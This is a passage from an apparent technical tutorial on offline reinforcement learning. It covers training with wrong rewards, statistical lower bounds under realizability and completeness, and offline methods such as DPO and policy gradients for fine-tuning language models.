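In the hopper and walker logs with wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the steps in which the robot falls, but they kept those steps in the main logs with true rewards. They then repeated the true-reward runs without those steps. On a hopper log of random actions, this raised ATAC's score with true rewards from 6 to 19, close to the 23 it had reached with rewards of zero. Much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on that log therefore came from the deletion. On the medium walker log, CQL scored 81 with true rewards and 15 or less with wrong ones, but it scored only 2 with true rewards once the falls were deleted, so its low scores with wrong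 rewards are weak evidence that the rewards were the cause.

The researchers also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each set of rewards, by trying up to four values and comparing the true scores. For ATAC on the medium hopper log, they chose 10 for true rewards, 100 for zeros and random numbers, and 1 for negated rewards. Someone with only the log couldn't compare true scores, so the experiment shows that wrong rewards can produce good policies, but not that a user would find them.

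### Why wrong rewards can be enough

The episodes in the hopper logs ended whenever the robot fell. Without the final step of each episode, the log contains no fallen robots, so the only way to stay within it for 1,000 steps is to stay upright. A pessimistic learner heavily penalizes leaving the log, so it learns to avoid doing so whatever the recorded rewards are. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". Cloning lacks this instinct, because an action that was common in the log may still lead to a fall a few steps later.

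Every half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, so staying within the log doesn't distinguish good running from bad. In most cases, training with wrong rewards gives about the same result as cloning at best.

The theorem makes this precise. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\tilde r$ the recorded one. Li and colleagues first show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

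$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ never leaving the states and actions that the log supports}$$

even though nobody programmed the constraint. The recorded rewards are compatible with many reward functions that differ only on unlogged actions. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all of them, down to some very low reward, including one that imposes a large fine for every unlogged action. A policy that does well despite the fine can't leave the log often.

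The other ingredient is what they call *positive data bias*. A log has it if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is also nearly optimal for the true reward, to within some $\epsilon$. The theorem then states that, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. The learned policy also has only a small chance of leaving the states in the log. The proof assumes that the log covers the best policy and ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

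Li and colleagues prove that a log has positive bias in several situations. One is when the wrong rewards rank the supported policies in the same order as the true rewards. Another is when the optimal policy produced the log, because only that policy then stays within what the log supports. A third is when longer episodes come from better behaviour, as with the hopper.

The help desk has none of these advantages. Every conversation ends after one reply, so A, B and E all stay within the log. If all rewards are set to zero, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule lowers the values of A, B and E to −0.03, −0.10 and −0.50, so it picks A. Random rewards also lead to A because it has the smallest penalty. Negated rewards do too, because A also has the lowest success rate and so the highest negated reward. The policy then solves 50% of problems instead of 80%, though the wrong rewards would have done no harm if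 A had been the best reply.

### What this means for benchmarks and for choosing data

A good benchmark score may therefore show that the log was helpful, not that the method learned from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well and measuring a log's bias by

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\hat J^* - \min\left(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negated}}\right)}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is the estimated score of the best policy and the other terms are the true scores of policies trained on wrong rewards. If $\hat J^*$ is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper log and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert log. A high number means that the rewards may hardly matter.

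Information about success can remain in a log even after someone deletes the rewards. In the robot-arm logs, the researchers ended an episode when the arm reached its goal and cut off failures after 500 steps. ATAC trained with zeros in place of rewards inserted a peg in 88% of trials, compared with 82% when trained with the true rewards and 58% for cloning. But the end-of-episode marker still showed which attempts had worked. Li and colleagues note that the original version of these tasks has no such marker, and that its logs would generally lack the bias.

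This also qualifies the advice to collect varied data. Park and colleagues found that varied logs usually trained better policies, but they used the correct rewards. When the rewards are unreliable, a policy trained on a varied log has more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. ATAC's scores on the two hopper logs fit this, since wrong rewards didn't lower its score on the medium log but lowered it considerably on the more varied one.

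Choosing the training data can also help control behaviour. In a further test on 16 logs of simulated robots with safety limits, Li and colleagues removed every step that had incurred a safety cost and then trained ATAC as usual. ATAC met the cost limit on nine logs, while the best specialised method for each log, which could use all the data and was given the limit, met it on seven. On the four tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

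The same mechanism can preserve unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that changing the rewards won't easily correct them. For example, if a help desk had never sent its best reply to customers writing in a second language, the log would contain no examples of it for those customers, and increasing the reward for solving their problems wouldn't add any.

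Later researchers have used wrong rewards to test logs. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how to learn rewards from people's preferences, trains policies on the same three kinds of wrong reward before using a log. The reasoning is that if these policies score well, results on that log can't show whether a method has learned people's preferences.

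*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports similar robustness in a medical task, where patients label the data to express what they want from their treatment. The researchers reversed labels to imitate extreme mistakes, and performance fell significantly only when all the labels were wrong. They suggest that pessimism may be the cause and consider the result good for safety. That may be right, but pessimism, if it is the cause, would also limit how much a patient's correct labels could change the treatment.

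Where rewards do matter, it helps to know which ones to collect. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a log of states and actions in which only a few lines can be scored. A model trained on those scores fills in the rest. The paper separates the loss into a part due to the fixed data, which no labels can reduce, and a part due to uncertain rewards. Ideally, labels would reduce the second part by scoring the states that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the paper's method, SURE, chooses lines where the reward model is uncertain and that can lead to states that currently look valuable. In the paper's experiments, SURE performed well with fewer labels than competing selection methods.

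## What no algorithm can learn from a fixed log

The guarantees for pessimistic learners apply when the states fit in a table, or when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Most real tasks meet neither condition. Customers rarely write the same message twice, so a learner must generalize from one state to others, which requires an assumption about how values vary between states. Since 2020, theorists have proved that even under several natural assumptions, some problems need more data than anyone could collect, whatever the algorithm.

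### What a lower bound rules out

Two help desks that differ only in how well reply C works produce identical logs if neither ever sends C. An *information-theoretic lower bound* extends this argument to worlds whose logs differ, but only slightly. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities that two worlds give to each possible log of $n$ lines. The *total variation distance* $D_{\text{TV}}(P_1,P_2)$ is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if any log reveals which world produced it. If both worlds are equally likely, any method that guesses between them from the log is wrong with probability at least

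$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - D_{\text{TV}}(P_1,P_2)\right)$$

If the best policy differs between the worlds, a method that guesses the wrong world earns less reward. The average loss then stays high until the log is long enough for a method to tell the worlds apart. As with reply C, the argument applies to any method, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help.

Che explains that a problem is usually considered solvable if the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with quantities such as the length of the task and the accuracy required. This amount may also grow with the coverage coefficient and with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but not with the number of states.

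### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of Q-functions that the learner can represent, for instance with a particular neural network. *Realizability* means that the right one is in the set:

$$Q^* \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $Q^*$ gives the values under the best policy. A stronger version, all-policy realizability, requires $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$ for every policy $\pi$.

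In supervised learning, realizability is enough because the log contains the outcomes being predicted. Someone who wants to predict whether reply A will work can compare each candidate predictor with those outcomes. With 1,000 log lines, one candidate's measured error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of its true rate, at 95% confidence. For a thousand candidates at once, the margin rises only to 7.3 points.

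The log usually doesn't contain the total future reward under the best policy, because nobody was following that policy. The learner instead compares a candidate $f$ with the Q-learning target, which depends on $f$ itself:

$$(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\right]$$

The true function satisfies $Q^* = \mathcal{T}Q^*$. *Bellman completeness* requires that the learner can represent the target of every candidate, including the wrong ones:

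$$\mathcal{T}f \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

A small example shows what can happen otherwise. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both states are worth zero. The learner can represent only values of the form $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2, which include the true values at $\theta = 0$. But whenever $\theta$ isn't zero, both states have the target $2\gamma\theta$, which the learner can't match because its value for state 2 is always double its value for state 1. If the log contains both states equally often, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies $\theta$ by $6\gamma/5$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the error grows by 8% per round and is about 2,200 times its original size after 100 rounds. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* cites a 1996 proof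 that such divergence is possible even with infinite data.

Completeness is also an awkward assumption because adding functions to a set can break it. In this example, a set containing only the zero function would be complete, but adding the other functions makes it incomplete. A larger network may therefore satisfy completeness less well than a smaller one in offline reinforcement learning. This differs from supervised learning, where a richer set of functions can only bring the best candidate closer to the truth.

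Minimising the mismatch between $f$ and its target directly, instead of fitting in rounds, would give the right answer in this example, but it can favour a wrong function when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, so its correct value is 0.5. The correct function then misses its target by 0.5 on every line. A wrong function that gives all three states a value of 0.5 matches its target perfectly on those lines. Two independent outcomes from the same state would let the learner correct for the noise, but a help desk can't serve the same customer twice from the same starting point. The standard remedy is to estimate the noise with another set of functions, which must then contain $\mathcal{T}f$ for every candidate $f$, so a form of completeness is required again.

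### Well-spread features and exponential amounts of data

Those examples are failures of particular algorithms. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a limit for all of them. They assume that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the log covers all directions of feature space as evenly as possible. For feature vectors $\phi$ of length at most 1, this means

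$$\sigma_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^\top\right]\right) = \frac{1}{d}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. If the task has one step, ordinary least squares works well under these conditions. If it has $H$ steps, any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ logged lines to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

In the task used for the proof, each step has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, and only the ordinary states are in the log. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, scaled so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. The learner can calculate the special state's value from logged data, but this multiplies any error by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Ordinary states can lead to the next step's special state, so the enlarged error enters their values and is multiplied again when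 the learner calculates the value of the special state in their own step.

With eight features, the error doubles at every step. Over ten steps, a difference of 1/1,024 in the average final reward of the ordinary states becomes a difference of 1 in the value of a policy that starts in the special state. The final rewards are noisy, either 1 or −1, and the other logged rewards are all zero, so detecting an average of 1/1,024 takes on the order of a million lines of the log. A 20-step version would take about a trillion. But one new episode from the start state would distinguish the two worlds, because the policy earns 0.5 at its first step in one and nothing in the other.

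The log contains none of the special states, so its concentrability coefficient is infinite and its coverage is poor in the sense used earlier. Covering the features is therefore no substitute for covering the states. Wang and colleagues also bound the squared error of the standard least-squares method by an expression containing the product $C_1 C_2 \cdots C_H$, where $C_h$ measures the shift in features at step $h$. If every factor is 1.5, the product over 20 steps is about 3,300. Completeness for the policy under evaluation would remove this exponential growth.

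### Full coverage and states that no policy reaches

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would not be enough even if the log covered every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their construction, the learner has only two candidate functions, one of which gives the true values of every policy, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for all policies. Any method still needs a number of logged lines that grows at least as fast as $S^{1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of states.

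Their construction can be described as a choice at the help desk. The desk can send a standard reply, worth 0.375, or refer the customer to a random specialist from a list. The log also contains cases handled by specialists who aren't on the list, and whom no referral can reach. Cases end in success (worth 1), failure (worth 0), or, only with unlisted specialists, an outcome Z whose reward is not in the log. Leaving out discounting, the two possible worlds are:

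| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on the list | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Their success rate | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rate of outcome Z among the others | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged specialist cases that end in success | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged specialist cases that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of a referral | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The desk should send the standard reply in World 1 and refer the customer in World 2, but the overall rates in the log are the same in both worlds. The log includes some referrals, but each line records a single step. One line may show that a referral went to specialist 812, while a separate line, if there is one, shows how a case with specialist 812 ended. With enough specialists, hardly any name appears twice, so the learner can't connect referrals to outcomes.

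Foster and colleagues call this problem *over-coverage*. If the log contained only the listed specialists, their success rate would be obvious. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include scenes where someone had placed it on a shelf. The robot can't get there by itself, but the learning algorithm isn't given that information. With new checks, about 50 referrals would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 1/4 from 1/2.

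Logs collected by running policies in the real environment contain no unreachable states, but they can contain many that are very rarely reached. The paper proves that the amount of data needed to learn from these logs must still grow either with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

Completeness fails in this example. The true values are the same for all specialists, but the targets computed from the wrong candidate depend on who is on the list, so a complete set would need a separate function for every possible list. Chen and Jiang had already shown that completeness, realizability and coverage of all policies are together sufficient. But logs rarely cover all policies in practice, so theorists wanted to know whether completeness would also be enough when the log covers only the best policy.

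### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Liu, Snyder and Wei proved in 2026 that it isn't. Their construction can also be set at a help desk, with some imagination.

The desk opens each conversation with reply u or reply v. One earns a reward of 1 in 50% of cases and the other in 50.1%. The customer then receives one of two million case codes. Half the codes lead to department A and half to department B, but the learner can't tell which from the code itself. The worse opening reply always produces a code for A, and the better one always produces a code for B. Finally, the department sends x, y or z. One of x and y is harmful in both departments, and the learner doesn't know which.

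| | z | The harmless one of x and y | The harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Department B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The best policy opens with the reply that leads to B and then sends z, for an average total of 1.501. The log contains u and v equally often, and the departments always sent z. The log therefore covers everything the best policy does well, with a coefficient of 2.

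The learner has a complete set of four candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct. All four give every case code a value of 1, because either department can earn 1 with the right final reply. They differ on whether u or v is worth 1.501 rather than 1.5, and on whether x or y is harmful. So the candidates determine the value of each opening reply to within 0.001, but not which one to send.

If the learner opens with the wrong reply, the customer reaches department A. To earn the 1 that is possible there, the learner would have to choose between x and y without any data. Guessing earns −0.5 on average, so it should send z and earn 0. The total is then 0.5 instead of 1.501. An error of 0.001 in the values has reduced the reward by 1.001, whereas failing to distinguish two actions with similar values usually loses only the difference between those values.

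The log offers two ways to find out which opening reply leads to B. One is to compare success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which takes about 2.7 million lines for 95% reliability. The other is to find a case code that appears both in a line about an opening reply and in a line about a department. With two million codes, the learner needs about 1,400 lines of each kind to expect one match. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the opening replies, $m$ the number of codes per department and $n$ the number of lines of each kind. The proof shows that the average loss is at least

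$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{6n^2}{m} - 4\sqrt{n}\,\Delta\right)$$

when $m$ is at least $4n^2$. With 100 lines of each kind, every method loses at least 0.45 on average, almost as much as choosing the opening reply by tossing a coin. One new conversation would reveal which department u leads to.

To get a bound for smaller losses, Liu and colleagues make the difficult situation rare, so that most of the log is irrelevant to it. Reducing the average loss to $\varepsilon$ then takes at least on the order of

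$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

lines, where $S$ is the number of states. This doesn't conflict with the guarantees for tables, which also require more data as the number of states grows.

If the log kept whole conversations together, the analyst could look up which department followed each opening reply. The paper therefore includes a longer version in which customers pass through many stages, each with an action that draws a new code at random from both departments. The behaviour policy takes that action half the time at every stage, so nearly every logged conversation loses the connection between its opening and its end. The best policy never takes that action. Learning from whole episodes then still requires a number of them that is exponential in the length of the task or large by the same measures as before.

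### Separating estimation from decision

The example has two sources of difficulty, and Liu and colleagues build a general theory by separating them. The learner first uses the log to rule out candidate functions, which leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{conf}}$. It then has to choose a policy that does well in every world whose true values may be in that set. Their algorithm guarantees

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \text{Dec}_\lambda + \lambda\,\text{Est}$$

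The *estimation error*, Est, measures how badly the remaining candidates can violate the equation $f = \mathcal{T}f$ along the path of the best policy. It is the square of the average violation, and under completeness it shrinks roughly like $C^{\pi^*}/n$, where $C^{\pi^*}$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The *decision complexity*, Dec, is the outcome of a game:

$$\text{Dec}_\lambda = \min_{\rho}\,\max_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\left[J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi) - \lambda D_M\right]$$

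The learner chooses a policy, possibly at random from a distribution $\rho$. An imaginary opponent then chooses a world $M$, whose best policy is $\pi_M$, to make the learner's loss large. The penalty $D_M$ is the estimation error the learner would have if $M$ were the true world. It discourages the opponent from choosing worlds that fit the remaining candidates badly.

With the case codes, the estimation error is only about one in a million, because the candidates differ by 0.001. But a wrong choice loses 0.5, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 500,000 for the penalty to cancel that loss. The guarantee also multiplies the estimation error by $\lambda$, which adds the 0.5 back. More accurate estimates help only once they can rule out the wrong candidates.

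The separation also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism, which finds the candidate function with the lowest best value and follows it. Suppose one candidate assigns two replies values of 1 and 0, and the other assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. The second candidate's best value is lower, so this rule sends the second reply and loses 1 if the first candidate is right. A learner that compares the worst case of each reply sends the first one and loses at most 0.02. The paper's algorithm takes this more cautious approach, but solving its game exactly is computationally difficult. Nobody has shown that the decision complexity is a tight measure of how hard a problem is.

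### Assumptions that restore learning

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that limit the decision complexity. The simplest is a clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state. For a gap of $\Delta$ and a task of $H$ steps,

$$\text{Dec}_\lambda \le \frac{H^2}{2\lambda\Delta^2} + \lambda\,\text{Est}$$

so a gap ten times smaller makes the first term a hundred times larger. If one opening reply succeeded 25 points more often than the other, about 43 logged openings would identify it with 95% reliability.

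When actions vary continuously, as drug doses do, there can be no gap in value between the best action and the next best, because actions close to the best one are almost as good. For such tasks, the paper's alternative condition requires values to fall at some minimum rate as the action moves away from the best.

The remaining condition is regularisation towards a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The learner maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from that policy. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, the best policy is

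$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

A small error in $Q$ now changes the policy only slightly, instead of switching it from one action to another. The coverage requirement also becomes stronger, because the best policy uses every action that the reference policy uses. If the reference policy sometimes sent x and y, the log would have to include them too. But the guarantee applies to the regularised objective, so the learner may still do worse than the policy that would be best without the penalty.

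Any of these can be combined with a condition that keeps the estimation error small, such as completeness or a set of functions that contains the best policy's visitation ratio for states and actions. The table shows these and other results listed by Liu and colleagues and by Che. "Yes" means that a reasonable amount of data is enough in principle.

| What the log covers | What the learner can represent | Further condition | Learnable? |
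|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | Values of every policy | None | No |
| All policies | Values of every policy, linear in known features | Whole episodes | Yes |
| All policies | Best values, with completeness | None | Yes |
| Every possible next state | Best values | None | Yes |
| Best policy | Best values, with completeness | None | No |
| Best policy | Best values, with completeness | Clear gap or regularisation | Yes |
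| Best policy | Values of every policy, with completeness | None | Yes |
| Best policy | The true model of the environment | None | Yes |

The last two rows are consistent with the case-code example because their assumptions require a very large set of candidates there. To represent the value of "always send z", a learner needs functions that give A codes a value of 0 and B codes a value of 1. To represent the true environment, it also needs a candidate with the right division of the codes. There are so many possible divisions that the logarithm of the number of candidates is about 1.4 million, and the data requirement grows with that logarithm. A small set can include the best values only because they are the same for every code.

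Whole episodes help because they show which outcomes followed which choices, and because the learner can add up several logged rewards before relying on an estimate. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that whole episodes can be enough for evaluating policies. Che suspects that they would also be enough when the log covers only one good policy and the learner can represent the values of all policies, but nobody had proved it when the tutorial appeared in 2025. Other researchers are trying to avoid assuming completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees that don't require it, although one of its bounds for refining the estimates still includes an error term for incompleteness.

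### How closely real data resemble the worst case

A lower bound shows that some problem satisfying the assumptions is hard, not that a typical one is, and the problems in these proofs are unusual. The case codes are meaningless labels, whereas a real customer's message usually contains clues about which department will handle it. A neural network could use those clues to group similar cases even if no message appeared twice.

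The lower bounds can also be weak numerically. In the construction with unreachable states, the proof guarantees a large loss only for logs of up to about 50 lines when there are a billion states. The upper bounds can require an impractical number of episodes, even for problems the theory counts as learnable. The guarantee in the table for learning from whole episodes requires about $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For a coefficient of 16, ten steps, two features and an error of 0.1, that is about $10^{15}$ episodes, before constants and logarithms.

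The theorems also don't explain every failure in experiments. The construction of Foster and colleagues needs random transitions, because realizability and coverage of all policies are sufficient for learning when each action always has the same result. Simulated robots are close to that case, so their failures on very large logs probably have other causes, such as gaps in coverage or errors that build up over many steps. The construction may be more relevant to help desks and hospitals, where the results of actions are often random.

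Some conditions used in the proofs are common in practice, though. Companies merge logs from different systems, store single steps without a conversation identifier, and always follow up in the same way. An analyst can look for these in her data. If a policy's high value depends on a follow-up action that the log never contains, she should treat that value as unsupported, even if the policy's first action appears thousands of times. Keeping the steps of each conversation linked takes little work and removes the simplest versions of the two constructions with hidden groups.

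The assumptions themselves are harder to check. Even a good fit to the logged targets doesn't establish that the true Q-function is in the learner's set. If the learner performs badly, switching to a larger network might make the set realizable but less complete. A gap between the best two actions is also hard to confirm, because estimating a small gap takes as much data as finding the better action.

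## Training a language model on a fixed set of scored answers

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. A fixed training file typically contains a few answers to each prompt and a score for each answer, such as 1 for right and −1 for wrong. We can also treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state. The next state is then the old state plus the new token, so the transitions are deterministic, as *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes. The lower bound with the unlisted specialists needed random transitions, so it doesn't apply here.

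Coverage is still a problem, because a file might hold eight answers to a question that has more possible answers than anyone could list. Most methods in this area raise or lower the probabilities of the logged answers instead of fitting a Q-function, so they avoid the inflated values that made DDPG fail. But a model's probabilities must add up to 1 and all depend on the same parameters, so training on the logged answers also changes the probabilities of the unlogged ones.

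### Three losses

The simplest method discards the wrong answers and trains the model to reproduce the right ones:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y^+$ is a correct answer. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or behavioural cloning of the correct answers in the log.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which dates from 2023, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, set out the derivation:

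1. The developer regularises towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. With a reward $r$ and a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has the form given earlier, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
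3. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that a person prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels.
4. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

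The developer therefore needs no separate reward model. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of the wrong one, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the right answer's probability halves and the wrong one's falls to an eighth of its starting value.

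The *offline policy gradient* doesn't need pairs. It gives each answer a reward $R$ of +1 or −1 and maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\;\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token (a geometric mean). If a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at every token, its total probability is less than one in a billion, but the average is still 0.9. The gradient is

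$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{|y|}\;\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\;\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The reward sets the direction, and the factor after it gives less weight to answers that the model has come to consider unlikely.

This objective resembles inverse propensity scoring, but it doesn't divide by the propensity, and it uses the average token probability instead of the product of all the token probabilities. These changes keep the weights between 0 and 1. But $J$ no longer estimates how many problems the model would solve, so a developer can't use the training curve to measure the model's accuracy.

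### Why wrong answers are hard to learn from

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem usually has a lot in common with a right one, such as the notation, the set-up and several correct steps. Lowering its probability can therefore lower the probability of the right solution too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this *gradient entanglement*. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, these change by about

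$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\left(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. Suppose that $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The dot product is then 1.6, so the right answer's log-probability changes by $-0.6C$ and the wrong one's by $-2.4C$. The gap widens, as the loss requires, but the right answer has become less likely.

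Yuan and colleagues also work out which tokens in the right answer lose probability when the two answers differ in a single token. To a first approximation, the tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the right token at the difference gains probability, and the shared tokens after it lose probability. For example, suppose the next shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the right token and 0.6 after the wrong one. Language models use a softmax to turn scores into probabilities, so the push on a token's score is 1 minus its probability. Training pushes the shared token's score up by 0.1 in the right answer and down by 0.4 in the wrong one. If the two contexts are similar enough for the model to treat them alike, the net push is downwards.

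Researchers tested this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the mood of short messages. The probability of the right answer rose when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both labels were followed by the same extra words, and the drop was larger when there were more of these words.

The imbalance also grows as training continues. The push on a wrong token rises from 0.1 when its probability is 0.9 to 0.9 when its probability has dropped to 0.1, while the push on a right token shrinks as its probability rises. Both DPO and the offline policy gradient contain a factor that eventually weakens the push on wrong answers, but it can act late. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown more than three-billion-fold.

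*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) argues that DPO's preference model suits mathematics badly, because a right answer is always preferred to a wrong one and the Bradley–Terry formula can represent that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The loss therefore keeps falling as the wrong answer's probability approaches zero, however large $\beta$ is. The paper also compares gradients on three kinds of data: one-word verdicts on film reviews, chatbot conversations, and solutions to competition problems. The updates from good and bad answers opposed each other most strongly on the competition problems, where the wrong answers also had consistently larger gradients than the right ones.

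When the right and wrong answers in the file both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Nobody has scored those answers, just as nobody scored reply C in the help desk example.

Several methods try to penalise wrong answers more selectively. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on a rejected token if suppressing it would work against the preferred answer, or against preferred answers in general. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) removes some of the most destabilising updates from wrong answers, which helps when reusing old answers for longer. Chen and colleagues give wrong answers partial credit. A second language model compares each wrong solution with a reference solution and marks the first error, so an answer that first goes wrong at the fourth of five steps counts as three-fifths valid. This requires a new judgement of every wrong answer, which a file containing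 only final scores can't supply.

### PCL-Reasoner: 30,215 answers scored once

In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of the offline policy gradient among these studies, using a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They first fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 666,000 worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528. The resulting model, PCL-Reasoner-V1, was already good at competition problems.

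They then chose 6,068 hard problems with known answers and had V1 write eight solutions to each. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the final answers with the known ones. The researchers dropped problems on which all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong, and they dropped right solutions longer than 48,000 tokens so that the model wouldn't learn to favour length. This left 14,512 right solutions and 15,703 wrong ones. Training took 800 steps with 128 solutions each, so it used each solution about 3.4 times. It generated no new solutions.

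The test used two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems per year. The model attempted each problem 32 times.

| | Before | After | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7% | 90.9% | 22,535 tokens | 30,560 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 85.6% | 25,993 tokens | 39,835 tokens |

The 2024 gain equals about one and a half problems out of 30, and the 2025 gain less than half a problem. Most of the improvement came from solutions longer than 32,000 tokens, where V1 had done poorly. The answers became much longer even though the researchers had removed the longest correct solutions.

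So a fixed file of scored answers can improve a model that is already strong. Lu and colleagues also call offline training more stable and efficient than online methods, but they didn't train V1 online on the same problems. They compared it with other published models, which had different training data. Lanchantin and colleagues did run a matched comparison of offline and online training, using DPO. Lu and colleagues also don't report training on the 14,512 right solutions alone, so we can't tell how much the wrong ones contributed.

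They expect the best examples in the file to limit the method's performance, and they recommend it for refining models that already do well. They also argue that the mismatch between the file and the changing model, a central worry in offline reinforcement learning, might matter less when fine-tuning language models, partly because a model that is already strong needs only small changes.

### Slowing the penalty before it does damage

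Oh and colleagues keep the offline policy gradient but change its weights. In the ordinary version, the weight on a wrong answer falls only after its probability has fallen, and by then the shared steps may have suffered. Their method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), uses a forecast of the probability instead. It assumes that training will continue in the direction it has taken so far:

$$\hat p(v) \;\propto\; p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

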